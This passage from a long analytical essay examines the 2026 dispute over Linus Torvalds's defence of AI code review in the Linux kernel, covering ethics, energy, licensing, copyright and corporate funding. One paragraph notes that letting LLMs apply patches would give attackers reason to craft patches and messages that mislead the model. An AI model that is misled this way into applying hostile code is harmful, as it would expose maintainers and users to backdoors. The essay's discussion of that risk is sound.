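The post may matter more to people who were undecided or whose managers were. Companies were already pushing employees to use these tools in 2025. On the kernel community's social network, one developer shared a comment by Lyude Paul, who works at Red Hat, about rules that go further than requiring people to "own" the code they submit. She wrote that for many people who need their jobs, such rules may be the only thing that lets them contribute responsibly without trouble from their employers.

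One reader called this nonsense, arguing that the project has all the leverage because an employer that wants its code in Linux has to accept the project's terms. That is true, but it supports Paul's argument more than it undermines it. Leverage helps an employee only if the project has a rule the employee can show to a manager. Without one, "the maintainers might not like it" is a weak reason to spend an extra day checking an agent's work.

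Torvalds's post gives that employee very little to quote, but a manager could quote its line about doubters never having used AI. The kernel's policy is more useful to the employee because it requires contributors to review AI-generated code themselves. Disagreement between managers and engineers is apparently common. The retreat that Fowler attended held a session on their differing views of LLMs, and the retreat's report ranks the gap between executives' and engineers' expectations as a bigger risk than any technical limitation. The worry about permission is therefore more convincing for managers than for vibe coders, who rarely ask for permission.

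### A rule for one project and a verdict on AI

In the thread that ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ had started, a user called kibiz0r also separated Torvalds's decision from his opinions. The user thought the post was probably the most pragmatic option for someone in Torvalds's position, but did not consider it a balanced assessment of what AI does to free software, the wider industry or society. For that, kibiz0r recommended several critics, including one who wrote an essay against the idea that AI is "just a tool".

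This is a sensible way to read the post. A maintainer has to decide which tools and patches to accept this month, and can do so without knowing whether the AI boom will be good for society. Torvalds partly separated the two questions himself when he left the economics of AI open. A reader can accept his decision about the kernel and still think AI companies do a great deal of harm.

☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ blamed capitalism for most of this harm. In a reply to kibiz0r, the commenter argued that AI is wasteful and centralised because companies develop it for profit, and that ethical rules will achieve little while the same companies own it. The commenter proposed developing AI in the open under public ownership. Kibiz0r answered that people have to deal with AI as it is, however it might have turned out under another system. That seems right for a maintainer, who can't put off a decision about Sashiko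 until the economy changes, but it doesn't refute the claim that capitalism caused most of the harm.

A third user asked how far anyone could separate the technology from the companies, given the computing power that good models need. This user argued that using a large company's service helps train its models and adds to its control. ☆ Yσɠƚԋσʂ ☆ replied that people could already run capable models themselves, citing Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model that fits on a laptop and, in the commenter's view, beats the best models of a couple of years ago.

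A model running on another user's own machine built a small app for drawing floor plans but couldn't cope with a text adventure game once the code grew large. Anthropic's Fable 5 then finished the game engine in about 45 minutes. The user was very impressed, despite disliking corporate-owned LLMs. One hobby project proves little, but the kernel is much larger than a text adventure, and Sashiko's public service ran on a Google model that Google paid for.

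Whether a project should allow AI tools is a separate question from whether AI is good overall, but the answer to one can affect the other. When a project as prominent as Linux accepts a company's tool, it lends that company some credibility, whatever the project's maintainers think of the AI industry. Anyone who believes the industry does serious harm may reasonably count that against the rule.

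Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reports that System76, a company that sells Linux computers, has banned AI-generated content from its COSMIC desktop. In the same October report, Torvalds says he really likes using AI. Linux and COSMIC can both be right, since they have different code and different people to check it. A project could also ban LLM-written code and still use an LLM to look for bugs.

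## The objection that Linux is political and AI's costs count

A developer can accept that Sashiko finds real bugs and still think Torvalds was wrong to set the ethics aside. Drew DeVault, the free-software developer who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, made the fullest case for that view on 23 July. He called Torvalds's argument that the kernel project is about the technology "disingenuous and hypocritical".

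### DeVault's argument

The essay is a polemic, but its reasoning is orderly enough to number:

1. Torvalds acted politically when he chose GPLv2 for Linux, because the purpose of the licence is to change what other people do.
2. He objected to its successor, GPLv3, on moral grounds.
3. Someone who uses moral arguments when they suit him cannot fairly exclude them when they don't.
4. AI imposes serious costs on people who never chose to use it.
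5. Linux's approval lends legitimacy to the companies that make AI.
6. Torvalds and the kernel community should therefore discuss the ethics of AI honestly when they decide how to use it.

DeVault's conclusion is milder than his tone. He plainly wants the kernel to change its policy, but he argues only that objectors should get a hearing, and a maintainer could give them one and still vote for Sashiko. He thinks they need a hearing because they can't realistically fork Linux and because contributors increasingly have to deal with Sashiko, whether or not they want to.

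### The two licences

Torvalds's licences for Linux have set conditions on what other people can do with his work. The first, in 1991, barred them from charging money for copies. He replaced it the next year with GPLv2, which lets companies sell Linux if they share their source code.

DeVault admits that GPLv2 has a technical justification. The license pushes companies to contribute their drivers to the kernel, which makes the kernel better. He still calls the choice of license political because it works by influencing other people and puts the good of the kernel ahead of their interests.

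That seems right, but a supporter of Torvalds can agree and reply that only the method is political. The licence puts pressure on companies so that Linux gets better code, which is the aim Torvalds named in July. Rejecting AI because of data centres' effect on electricity prices would use the project's influence for a different purpose, since nobody expects that to improve the code. GPLv2 shows that kernel developers exercise power over outsiders, but not that they have ever done so for the outsiders' benefit.

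GPLv3 is the better example for DeVault. The Free Software Foundation, which also wrote GPLv2, published it in 2007, after TiVo had sold video recorders that ran Linux but blocked modified copies. GPLv3 requires makers of consumer devices to let owners install modified versions of the software. Torvalds objected that a software licence should not dictate how companies build hardware, and Linux stayed on GPLv2. According to DeVault, Torvalds reasoned "from morality and ethics", objected to both the licence's terms and the way the foundation introduced it, and called for a tacit boycott of the foundation. DeVault supports none of this with quotations, so readers have only his word for the boycott in particular. But the hardware objection is moral enough to support his argument, because it concerns what authors may fairly demand of other people and has little to do with the kernel's performance.

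The same objection suggests a better defence of Torvalds than the one he gave. If programmers should not use their licence to control other people's hardware, perhaps they should not use Linux to discipline the AI industry either. Someone can consistently hold both views if they think the project should ask outsiders for little more than their code. DeVault doesn't consider this defence. But "Linux should use its influence narrowly" is itself a moral position, so Torvalds would have to defend it against people with a different one, and could no longer describe their side as religious and his own as technical.

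The charge of hypocrisy also helps DeVault less than it seems to, because Torvalds could fix any inconsistency just as easily by withdrawing his old complaints about GPLv3 as by listening to new ones about AI. DeVault makes a stronger argument in the same essay, that Linux has enormous influence over the world and the people in charge of it should use that influence responsibly. This argument doesn't depend on anything Torvalds said about licences, and it applies even if Linux's purpose is purely technical, since the people who run a technical project are still responsible for the harm it causes.

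### How much room "primarily" leaves for ethics

DeVault writes that Torvalds shuts down the ethical discussion entirely. But in the post Torvalds wrote "primarily based on technical merit", which at face value ranks ethics second without excluding it.

Developers could rank technical merit above ethics in two ways. They could weigh all considerations together and give technical merit the most weight, in which case a serious enough harm could still outweigh a modest improvement to the code. Or they could consider ethics only when the technical arguments are evenly balanced. Torvalds thinks AI is unquestionably useful, so under the second rule ethics would play no part in this dispute.

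Torvalds's conduct in the thread fits the tie-break rule better, since he treated Pinchart's ethical objection as a reason to end the discussion. DeVault slightly overstates the sentence's meaning but is right about how Torvalds applied it.

Kernel developers don't always judge code on technical merit alone, either. DeVault mentions bcachefs, a file system he credits with high technical excellence but low "social/political competence". Torvalds dropped it from Linux in 2025 after its lead developer clashed repeatedly with other maintainers over the kernel's procedures.

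Torvalds could fairly answer that a developer who keeps fighting colleagues eventually harms the code too. But that answer covers only conduct inside the project, and DeVault is mostly concerned with people outside it, such as a family in another country whose electricity bill has gone up. DeVault does make one point that counts even on Torvalds's terms, that refusing to discuss ethics may drive away talented contributors. Losing many of them would be a technical loss.

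### Hardware, energy, water and jobs

DeVault argues that AI companies harm people in several ways. They push up the price of consumer hardware, so a better kernel patch is no use to people who can no longer afford a computer to run it on. Their data centres burn fossil fuels, or take clean electricity that other industries need to replace their own fossil fuels. The data centres disrupt fresh water supplies and raise the price of power for households that need air conditioning. DeVault also says the companies' technology pushes people out of work and into poverty.

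DeVault doesn't estimate AI's share in any of this, and some of his claims are much better than others. The weakest is about heat. He points to heat waves above 50°C in India and tens of thousands of deaths, but carbon dioxide builds up over many decades and the AI boom is only a few years old. The deaths are a reason to worry about any new source of emissions, but they are little evidence of what AI has done so far. He also calls the AI build-out by far the world's fastest-growing energy consumer. Even if it is, its total use may not be large, because something that started small can grow faster than steelmaking while using far less energy.

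Hardware prices are a more direct harm, because AI companies buy memory chips that home computers also need. In one online discussion, a commenter whose employer requires AI said it had helped at work, but blamed it for friends no longer being able to afford gaming PCs. Someone else replied that companies, not software, buy the memory, and had heard of a lawsuit accusing the three big memory makers of coordinating their price rises. Another participant thought the real problem was how much money AI companies have, and wrote that a tin of coffee beans might cost $100 if they had decided to buy the world's coffee instead of building data centres. These replies spread the blame more widely, but people buying computers still pay the higher prices.

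In the same discussion, one participant argued that a data centre beside a large lake in a rainy region needn't be a problem, and that water used for cooling isn't necessarily lost. A critic answered that in practice the companies take water that residents need and run on dirty "temporary" gas generators, and that people should judge AI by its actual use. The reply was that people should judge companies by their behaviour and a technology by its best application, or they would repeat the mistakes that held back nuclear power.

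That rule is reasonable for a government deciding what to permit, since it can require better sites and cleaner power. A maintainer deciding whether to connect a mailing list to Sashiko has no such control, because the service runs in whichever data centres Google uses. The critic's standard is therefore more useful for kernel developers.

DeVault asks how many tonnes of carbon dioxide would be acceptable in exchange for better code review. For kernel review alone, the number is probably tiny. If Sashiko carried out half a million reviews a year at one kilowatt-hour each (both figures are guesses), it would use 500 megawatt-hours, about as much as 50 American households. If that total is ten times too low, it would equal the use of about 500 households, to check code that runs on billions of phones and servers. Writing patches with AI agents and training the models use more electricity, but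 kernel work can account for only a very small share of either.

DeVault could answer that everybody's share of AI's footprint is small, but together the shares add up to an industry's. That is true, so a small share doesn't excuse anyone by itself. But it is also a good reason to compare uses of AI by what they achieve for the energy they consume. Kernel review does very well on that comparison, because a single missed bug can leave a large part of the world's computers open to attack. A sensible effort to reduce AI's footprint would cut almost any other use first.

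One participant in the discussion of hardware prices said that businesses rarely pay for the environmental damage they cause, and that AI is only the latest example. Another suggested a modest tax on each token (the small unit of text that AI companies bill for) to support people who lose out. DeVault's question is fair as long as governments don't charge for the damage. If they did, the price of AI would reflect it, and kernel developers could leave out much of the moral weighing they would otherwise have to do themselves.

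His point about jobs applies only weakly to Sashiko, since it helps maintainers who already have more patches than they can read. The worry is much more serious for people starting out. In a forum thread on Torvalds's post, a recent computer science graduate wrote that they had taken a job outside technology because employers were forcing LLMs on everyone. They had enjoyed programming but didn't enjoy prompting a model. They didn't want AI to become normal, or to win approval from "people lots of others listen to like Linus Torvalds". Calculating how much energy patch review uses doesn't address the graduate's concern, which was the effect of Torvalds's approval on everybody else.

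### Whether Linux's approval helps AI companies

DeVault has the same concern. He calls Torvalds's narrow focus on technical uses "a generous gift" to the companies, and expects them to cite Torvalds's support in boardrooms and in meetings between lobbyists and governments. He asks what the companies do with their influence, and answers with a photograph of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other industry leaders at Donald Trump's inauguration. He adds that Sashiko mainly depends on Google's Gemini.

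Torvalds's opinion clearly carries weight with programmers. "I trust Linus to know what works and what doesn't," wrote one commenter, who cared only whether code was secure and worked. His wording also spread. *AI is not "just a tool"* (Brett Codes, September 2026) lists the justification of LLM-generated code in the Linux kernel among the places where the blogger keeps seeing the phrase "just a tool".

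But DeVault's claim about boardrooms and lobbyists is a prediction, and he gives no example of a company using Torvalds's support in this way. Torvalds also gave AI less support than DeVault implies. Windows Central thought Torvalds was asserting his authority, but pointed out that a careful reading of the post showed he wasn't advocating AI. A lobbyist might still read it less carefully and cite it as support.

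A refusal also may not have achieved much. A month before the dispute, Cecile (2026) argued in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that AI risks terrible harm to the world, but that people "cannot boycott it out of existence", though boycotts might help a little. If she is right, a ban on AI in the kernel would barely have inconvenienced the AI companies, and kernel developers would have given up a tool that finds bugs.

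Cecile offers Torvalds little support, however. She writes that people have accused her of pushing the moral questions aside, but that she can't stop thinking about them. She reached her view of boycotts by considering those questions at length, which is what DeVault wants kernel developers to do.

Torvalds could easily have addressed DeVault's worry about legitimacy without giving up Sashiko, by writing that the tool finds bugs and that the industry behind it does real harm. That would not have changed how anyone reviews patches, and a lobbyist would have found the post much harder to quote. He came fairly close when he set aside the economics of AI as an open question, but he mentioned none of the harms that DeVault lists.

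### The dispute over "just a tool"

In the week that Torvalds called AI a tool like any other, programmers on a discussion site were arguing about an older essay, *Stop saying that AI is just a tool* (Elavsky, 2025). Frank Elavsky, whose doctoral research is about how people make tools, agrees that AI is a tool and that it matters how people use it. He objects to the idea that nothing else matters.

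He compares AI to cars. Good driving matters, but seatbelts save good and bad drivers alike, oil damages the climate, and American planners built cities around the car that are miserable to walk in. No individual driver can fix the climate or the cities by driving well. He writes that even a hammer requires someone to cut down trees and dig up iron, and so requires laws about how to treat workers and land. With AI, it also matters how companies make and spread it, what waste it produces, and how it damages economies and the environment.

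Some of these harms occur before anyone uses the tool. One reader highlighted Elavsky's complaint that companies built their models on the theft of everything they could scrape from the internet. Whether or not "theft" is the right word, a maintainer who checks every Sashiko comment carefully does not help the people whose work went into the model.

The best reply in the discussion came from a commenter who still says AI is just a tool. The commenter agreed that looking at how one person uses a technology isn't enough, but argued that a society's choices about a tool, including a choice to ban it, are part of how people use it, not built into the tool. People can use nuclear technology to treat disease, power cities or bomb them, and they can choose whether to regulate the waste.

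This defence of the phrase works, but it also supports nearly all of Elavsky's case. If regulating a tool is part of using it, then so is deciding whether a project should adopt it, and the people who decide have to consider its wider effects. "It depends how we use it" would then be a reason to have the discussion that Torvalds tried to end.

A further exchange about nuclear technology helps to explain why the two sides kept arguing about different things. One participant objected that "nuclear technology" was too broad a term, because a nuclear bomb doesn't treat disease. The first commenter answered that an important medical isotope is made by splitting highly enriched uranium, the same process as in a bomb but controlled, and that defining tools too narrowly builds their use into the definition. Torvalds and his critics also defined the technology differently. He was judging a program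 that finds bugs, which is much easier to call a useful tool than everything Brett Codes includes in "AI", namely the industry, its leaders, its data centres and the products it sells.

*It's just a tool* (2026), from Complex Machinery, a newsletter about risk and AI, tries to separate the technology from the people promoting it. It describes generative AI as a perfectly good technology that follows naturally from earlier machine learning, and condemns the movement of sellers and enthusiasts who use distant promises to excuse environmental damage and sweeping job cuts. Torvalds, who hated the hype in 2024, might well agree. The separation is harder to maintain when one of the largest AI companies provides the technology as a service.

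People also meant different things by "just a tool". Some meant it as a plain fact, or as a reminder to colleagues that an LLM is not "a junior employee". Others were reminded of the American argument over guns, which places all the responsibility on the user and none on the manufacturer. A commenter on Torvalds's post called his version naive, arguing that heroin is a tool too and societies still have to manage it. Someone replied that related drugs spare surgical patients terrible pain. Both were right, so calling AI a tool does little to settle the dispute.

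By October, the argument had turned to definitions. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, argued that LLMs are automation, not tools, because nobody can wield them. Huahai (2026) replied the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill* that compilers and spreadsheets also work automatically, and that people wield them by choosing the inputs and examining the results. In Huahai's view, predictability makes some tools better than others, but something can be a tool without it.

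Huahai's argument is stronger, since a programmer who questions an LLM's explanation, tests its change and rejects it is directing the work. But showing that an LLM is a tool doesn't answer DeVault's objection to Torvalds. Cars are tools too, and Elavsky's points about oil and cities still apply to them.

### Open models as a remedy

A forum commenter, replying to a recommendation of Elavsky's essay, agreed with him that tools are not neutral but thought he had described symptoms and missed the cause. The commenter blamed capitalism for most of AI's harm, wanted public ownership as the remedy, and saw open models from China as the start of that remedy.

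Brett Codes questions whether running a model at home avoids the problem. A company still trained the model on data from somewhere, used computing power and natural resources to do it, and had its own reasons for making it. The commenter's own example, Qwen, supports this point because it comes from Alibaba, one of China's largest corporations. Anyone may download Qwen, but the public doesn't own it and had no say in how Alibaba made it.

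Open models would still address part of DeVault's objection. If Sashiko ran on one, using hardware that kernel developers controlled, Linux would no longer advertise Gemini with every review. But memory chips would not get cheaper, and the people whose work trained the model would be no better off. Sashiko might also find fewer bugs. Its developers tested it with Gemini, and someone would have to repeat the test with an open model to measure any difference.

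## "Slop versus free software": objections about freedom and corporate dependence

Free-software advocates objected that people should control the software they rely on, and nobody in the kernel project controls Gemini. This objection would apply even to an AI reviewer that made no mistakes and used very little electricity. Some advocates expressed it as a contrast between free software and "slop", a word that had a narrower meaning when kernel developers argued over it in January.

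### What Techrights meant by "slop"

The contrast came mainly from Roy Schestowitz, who runs the campaigning free-software site Techrights. On 20 July he published "When It Comes to Slop, Richard Stallman is Opposite of Linus Torvalds", a headline listed on the sister site Tux Machines (2026). Schestowitz was setting Stallman, who founded the free software movement and wrote the GPL, against Torvalds, the best-known programmer to use that licence.

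Schestowitz had taken Torvalds's side in February. *It Looks Like Linux Chief Linus Torvalds Made a Good Call* (Schestowitz, 2026) objected that the developer of bcachefs, a file system Torvalds had dropped, was now letting an LLM take over code that people used to audit. Schestowitz thought this was especially bad in software that stores people's data. Torvalds would presumably agree, since the kernel's policy requires a person to review generated code.

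By May, Schestowitz was calling Anthropic's products in general "slop", in an article that also made the unproved allegation that the Linux Foundation had taken bribes. After the July post, a forum user called ZILtoid1991 used the word just as broadly, predicting "a few extra years of AI slop" if projects as prominent as Linux made AI look legitimate.

Sashiko comments on other people's code, so it is slop only in this broad sense. But anyone who uses the word this way still has to explain what is wrong with a correct bug report from a closed model. "Slop" suggests that the report is bad, when the complaint is about who controls the model.

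Stallman himself made a different criticism in a January talk, covered in Slashdot's *Richard Stallman Critiques AI, Connected Cars, Smartphones, and DRM*. He proposed calling LLMs "Pretend Intelligence" because they generate text without understanding it and can't be relied on to avoid mistakes. The talk came six months before Torvalds's post and conflicts with it less than the Techrights headline suggests. Torvalds claimed that LLMs are useful, not that they understand anything, and a developer can check a bug report without trusting the tool that produced it.

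### The January exchange

In January, Lorenzo Stoakes and Torvalds had argued over whether the kernel's documentation should address slop. Torvalds saw "zero point" in doing so, because people who send slop won't label it. According to PC Gamer, he also wanted to keep AI out of the documentation because enough people were already predicting either disaster or a revolution in software engineering.

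Stoakes, one of the kernel's sharpest critics of slop, was talking about bad submissions that take up maintainers' time. In April, replying to Ted Ts'o in the thread that introduced Sashiko, he called LLM-written code "god-awful" and said he had recently rejected some AI-generated documentation. But in the same message he said LLMs were good at finding bugs and making sense of crash reports, which is the kind of work Sashiko does.

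Torvalds's response about labels answers Stoakes fairly well, because a rule can't stop people who ignore it. It doesn't answer Schestowitz, because someone who objects to corporate control of the models would still object if every contributor labelled their AI use honestly. In the remark that LWN reprinted, Ts'o complained, fairly, that people were using the term "AI slop" without defining what they meant by AI.

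### Freedom and "religious reasons"

Three days after Torvalds's post, Techrights published an item titled "Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software", which is the title of an essay by Stallman. Tux Machines (2026) also listed the item. The headline doesn't mention Torvalds, but the essay is about the old division between free software and open source. The two sides accept nearly all the same licences, so they can work together for years without resolving their disagreement.

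Free-software advocates have a reason to refuse a closed tool even if it works well, or at least to treat it as a temporary evil, because its users can't inspect or change it. People who support open source because it produces better technology have much less reason to refuse, particularly if the tool improves the open code. Torvalds reasoned like this second group when he contrasted better technology with "religious reasons".

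Stallman had noticed this about Torvalds long before. In an interview from around the time of the GPLv3 dispute, quoted by OSNews, he said that Torvalds's preference for the term "open source" "shows where he is coming from". He advised people who didn't want to lose their freedom not to follow Torvalds.

In a post quoted in Linux Today's *Unjustifiable Criticism of Richard Stallman by Linus Torvalds*, Torvalds said he loved GPLv2 but was no great fan of Stallman or the Free Software Foundation. He admired people who were passionate about something, but thought it often got ugly when that became "passion against something else". He may well have seen Pinchart's ethical objection as that kind of passion.

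"Religious" is still an unfair word for the free-software position, because it implies a belief held without reasons. Stallman's reason is that people who can't change a program depend on whoever can, and kernel developers can test that against their own experience.

### Whether the SFC's recommendations are anti-LLM

Pinchart had cited recommendations from the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) in support of his request, and Gushchin had called them broadly negative. The SFC published them in June, before Torvalds's post. It says they followed four years of work that included listening sessions with contributors to its member projects.

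The Software Freedom Conservancy's (SFC) *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* (FOSS is free and open source software) lists 14 recommendations in order of importance. At the top, it asks the community to "support, not just tolerate" people who reject LLMs outright, then calls employers' orders to use LLMs "unconscionable". These points alone could reasonably suggest that the SFC was against LLMs.

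The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) asks projects not to shun contributors who use LLMs. It says that even a project with a complete ban should thank such a contributor and gently explain why it won't take the patch, as it would with a newcomer's faulty first attempt. The SFC also considers a proprietary LLM an "appropriate strategic compromise" when it can massively speed up improvements to free software. That was too permissive for some of its followers. One replied to the announcement by quoting the line about not shunning people and adding "LOL WTF NOPE".

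Much of the SFC's practical advice is close to kernel policy. The SFC wants contributors to spend substantial time reviewing LLM output, understand it in depth, and name the system and its version in the commit log, much as the kernel's "Assisted-by" tag does. It goes further than the kernel by asking contributors to archive their prompts and notes as if these were part of the source code.

The SFC is therefore much better described as "anti-proprietary" than "anti-LLM". It writes that it detests using proprietary tools, and it asks people with the right skills to build freer LLM systems "as a matter of high priority". It mostly defers to outside experts on the environment and other social harms.

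The recommendations also give Pinchart only limited support. The SFC says that "unattended" contributions, which no human has vetted, belong only in areas that a project has set aside for them. If a Sashiko email counts as a contribution, it is an unattended one. But a subsystem that asks for the emails has arguably set aside its own list for them. On that reading, the SFC would accept the ext4 developers' choice and would object only if Sashiko emailed lists that hadn't opted in.

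Torvalds and the SFC agree that nobody should have to use AI. But the SFC wants projects to support people who refuse it, while Torvalds invited them to fork the kernel or leave. Gushchin's description shifted attention from this disagreement to whether Linux is anti-AI.

Torvalds also had a poor opinion of the SFC already. The SFC had sued the television maker Vizio over the source code of the Linux software in its TVs. In *GPLv2 affirmation…*, Torvalds called the SFC and Vizio "two bad parties" and welcomed a ruling that he thought confirmed his view that GPLv2 concerns access to source code, not control of the hardware. His low opinion of the SFC may have made him more willing to believe Gushchin's account of its position.

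### Copyright in generated text

Free-software advocates have a particular reason to care who owns AI output, because the GPL depends on copyright. Companies have to follow the license's conditions only because they would otherwise have no right to distribute the code. If a machine wrote a passage and nobody owns the copyright in it, nobody can enforce the GPL on that passage alone.

This poses little danger to the kernel for now. Ts'o understood the European position to be that human changes can bring a combined work under copyright, in which case a company could at most take isolated pieces. DeVault also counted only about 1,200 changes tagged as made with AI, while the kernel accepts tens of thousands of changes a year, though contributors may not have tagged every change they made with AI.

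An LLM may also reproduce text that somebody else owns. In April, Ts'o mentioned researchers who had extracted 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and worried that a paragraph from a published book about Linux might end up in the kernel's documentation. He suggested having an LLM list what the documentation lacked and a person write the missing parts from scratch. The researchers were trying to extract the book, so their result shows that a model can memorise a long text, but not how often it would repeat one when somebody asks for help with a driver.

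In May, Ellie (2026), a free-software contributor from outside the kernel project, objected to AI output in the kernel's own code in *Concerns about AI code in the kernel*, but wasn't much concerned about LLMs that point out bugs. Ellie's June follow-up, *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, was about coding agents in the separate collection of firmware files that Linux loads onto hardware. Neither complaint gives developers much reason to reject Sashiko's reviews.

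The SFC advises people not to jump to conclusions about copyright while the courts are still deciding. It is more definite that when someone gives an LLM a GPL-licensed codebase and asks for a patch, the patch must carry the project's licence. That doesn't solve the problem of memorised code, because a contributor can add a "Signed-off-by" line in good faith without knowing where the model got a particular function.

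Another objection concerns training data. A commenter in *The solution is to make sure those LLM tools help maintainers* wrote that Sashiko seemed to support only models trained on "stolen data". The commenter thought companies should ask maintainers before training on their code, and that open-source review would be a good place to start because plenty of suitable text is available ethically. The kernel's mailing lists hold decades of reviews. These might be enough to make an existing model better at reviewing patches, but a model needs far more text to learn to read code in the first place.

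### An open program that depends on closed models

Kernel developers had argued in May over whether Sashiko's reliance on a closed model mattered. Ts'o, the ext4 developer asking for Sashiko's reviews on his list, compared it to Intel's "zero-day" bot, which tests kernel changes and reports the ones that break something. The bot was closed source and copied its reports to the main kernel list. He wrote that hardly anyone complained, apart from some grumbling in the bar at a conference, because the reports were useful and contained few false alarms.

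Pinchart replied that Intel's bot was "the complete opposite" of Sashiko. The bot was a closed program that ran open-source compilers and code checkers, while Sashiko is an open program that runs closed tools. He thought Coverity, which Ts'o had also mentioned, might be a better comparison.

The difference matters if the company stops paying. If Intel had switched off its bot, developers could have run the same compilers themselves and written a new program to schedule the tests. If Google withdrew Gemini, they would still have Sashiko's code but would need another model to read the patches. Gushchin (2026) wrote in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that the system supports various LLMs, although in March his team had tested it mostly with Gemini and only slightly with Claude. Developers could therefore change supplier, but they would have to measure again how many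 real bugs the new model caught and how many false ones it reported.

Kernel developers have lost access to a proprietary tool before. From 2002 they tracked their code with BitKeeper, a proprietary program that its owner let them use free of charge. Free-software advocates objected, but Torvalds used it because he thought it was the best tool available. In 2005 the owner withdrew the free version, and Torvalds wrote the first version of Git within weeks to replace it. The objectors had been right about the risk, though Torvalds could fairly answer that the developers got years of use from BitKeeper and ended up with something better. But if they came to depend on a leading LLM and lost access to it, nobody could write a replacement in a few weeks.

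A better reply for Ts'o's side than pointing to the Intel bot is that if Sashiko vanished tomorrow, kernel developers would go back to reviewing patches as they did at the start of 2026, which would be a loss but not a crisis. That holds as long as Sashiko adds to human review, but the dependence becomes much more serious if maintainers start to plan their work around it.

### "Thank you Meta!"

Some of them appeared to be doing so by August. On the 18th, a message from the address of Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". The "glimmer of hope" was that they now had enough LLM budget and access ("thank you Meta!") to review each patch with several leading models, which got rid of some hallucinations. The message also proposed leaving the busy work to LLMs, which would manage Patchwork, edit commit messages and maybe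 apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed.

Using several models makes the networking maintainers less dependent on any one model, but they still depend on Meta's budget. Running several models on every patch presumably makes that budget harder to replace.

David Gerard, a writer and critic of the AI industry, responded on the kernel community's social network by adapting an old rhyme about British journalists. In his version, you can't hope to bribe a kernel developer, but "seeing what the man will do unbribed, there's no occasion to". Someone replied that the companies selling slop had now sold the maintainers a cure for it, and called this a protection racket. The industry probably creates some of the work that its reviewing tools relieve, since LLMs have made patches much easier to produce. But "racket" implies that the companies planned it, and overwhelmed maintainers needed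 help with the patches they received, whatever their source.

Jonathan Corbet, LWN's editor, more usefully pointed out that Gerard had left out the part about LLMs applying patches. Another reader mentioned XZ Utils, a compression program in which an attacker planted a backdoor in 2024 after spending years earning the maintainer's trust. The proposal was more cautious than this comparison suggests, because it covered only patches that a trusted person had reviewed. But it would still remove a point at which a second person might notice something wrong, and it would give attackers a reason to write patches and messages that mislead the LLM.

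Several replies blamed Torvalds, who hadn't written the message. One parodied his July post by calling Linux "a Meta project" instead of a social warrior project. The message is good evidence that Meta pays for AI review in one part of the kernel, but it doesn't show why Torvalds supports AI.

### Linux Foundation money and Torvalds's opinions

In a message to linux-media on 16 July, Giacomo Tesio wrote that the Linux Foundation's members included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, which together had trillions of dollars at stake in the AI bubble. He argued that they therefore didn't want anyone to treat objections to AI as legitimate. Nobody had to be in favour of AI, he wrote, but people who weren't would be "countered or silenced" wherever they might have influence. He concluded that Torvalds "faithfully serves the interests of his employers" and that no argument would count if it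 could annoy them.

The facts about funding are solid enough. OSNews' *Follow the money especially in open source* lists twelve platinum members that each pay the Linux Foundation $500,000 a year and twelve gold members that each pay $100,000. It counts six platinum members as AI companies or heavy investors in AI: Google, Huawei, Facebook, Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, which owns Red Hat. Anthropic is a gold member. At those rates, the six pay $3 million a year in total. OSNews also describes some of them as increasingly desperate for AI to pay off, and leaves readers to work out what that might mean for Torvalds.

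One forum commenter objected that only Anthropic really depends on AI, and that the others are among the largest companies in the world, with interests in nearly everything, so one could draw the same connection to almost any technology Linux supports. This is a good point about why they are members, since most of them would pay to support Linux even if LLMs didn't exist, but it doesn't show that they have no interest in what Torvalds says about AI.

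Torvalds's record is a stronger argument against Tesio. Big technology companies were already paying his employer in 2024, when he called AI 90% marketing. In Mumbai he complained about junk from LLMs and took back his tenfold productivity figure, which would be surprising if he couldn't risk annoying AI companies. He has also annoyed Foundation members before, as in 2012, when he swore at Nvidia during a talk at Aalto University only months after it had joined. Techrights' *Aalto Talk With Linus Torvalds* (2022) noted that he strongly supports the GPL, "unlike" his employer.

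That is hard to reconcile with another Techrights article, *What the Silencing of Neatnik Tells Us About Linus Torvalds* (Schestowitz, 2025), which argued that Torvalds, as an employee, isn't free to speak his mind even on technical subjects. In his February article, Schestowitz also credited big technology companies' money with bringing Rust into the kernel. Money may have played some part in each of these decisions, but it doesn't help much in understanding this one if it explains every decision equally well.

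The companies have far more at stake in AI than they did in 2024, as Tesio could reply, but he would still need some sign that they had pressured Torvalds. There are simpler explanations for Torvalds's change of mind. He saw LLMs find real bugs, and in August one helped him fix his own. He had also been comfortable with corporate involvement for decades. In a 2021 interview quoted by Slashdot, he said that Linux had always been open to commercial users and that he had consciously avoided an "anti-corporate mindset".

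His employer's funding is still a conflict of interest. It is a good reason to check his claims about AI against evidence from people with less to gain, but not to dismiss his arguments without considering them, as Tesio did.

The companies can also influence the kernel without changing Torvalds's mind. Google paid for Sashiko and Meta paid for the networking reviews, so overworked maintainers could use them immediately. Nobody has offered maintainers a comparable budget for more human reviewers or for a model the project could run itself. A maintainer with too many patches will usually take whatever help is available, and companies that sell AI currently decide much of what is available.

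## Torvalds's tone and his dismissal of doubters

Much of the criticism was about the way Torvalds wrote. He could have allowed AI review without mentioning social warriors. Some people found him rude. Others objected to his claim that anyone who doubts AI's usefulness "clearly hasn't actually used it", or thought he had treated a request for human checking as a call for a ban. Commentators often merged these complaints, though one could be justified without the others.

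### Bluntness and insults

Theo Browne called Torvalds "based" for the post, and some news sites were nearly as positive. Richard Devine printed the whole message in Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds*. He liked the approach and thought it was simply pragmatic. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds reaffirms that Linux is not anti-AI* called the post "another well crafted message". A top-rated comment under Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds To Critics of AI Coding On Linux* praised him for understanding that "ideologues only make technical endeavors worse".

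Most of this is praise for the decision rather than the tone. The bluntness did give contributors an unambiguous answer from the only person who could provide one, whereas a long diplomatic message might have left both sides thinking they had won. But "that's not the position of the Linux kernel" and "We're not forcing anybody to use it" were enough to make the ruling clear without the lines that caused offence.

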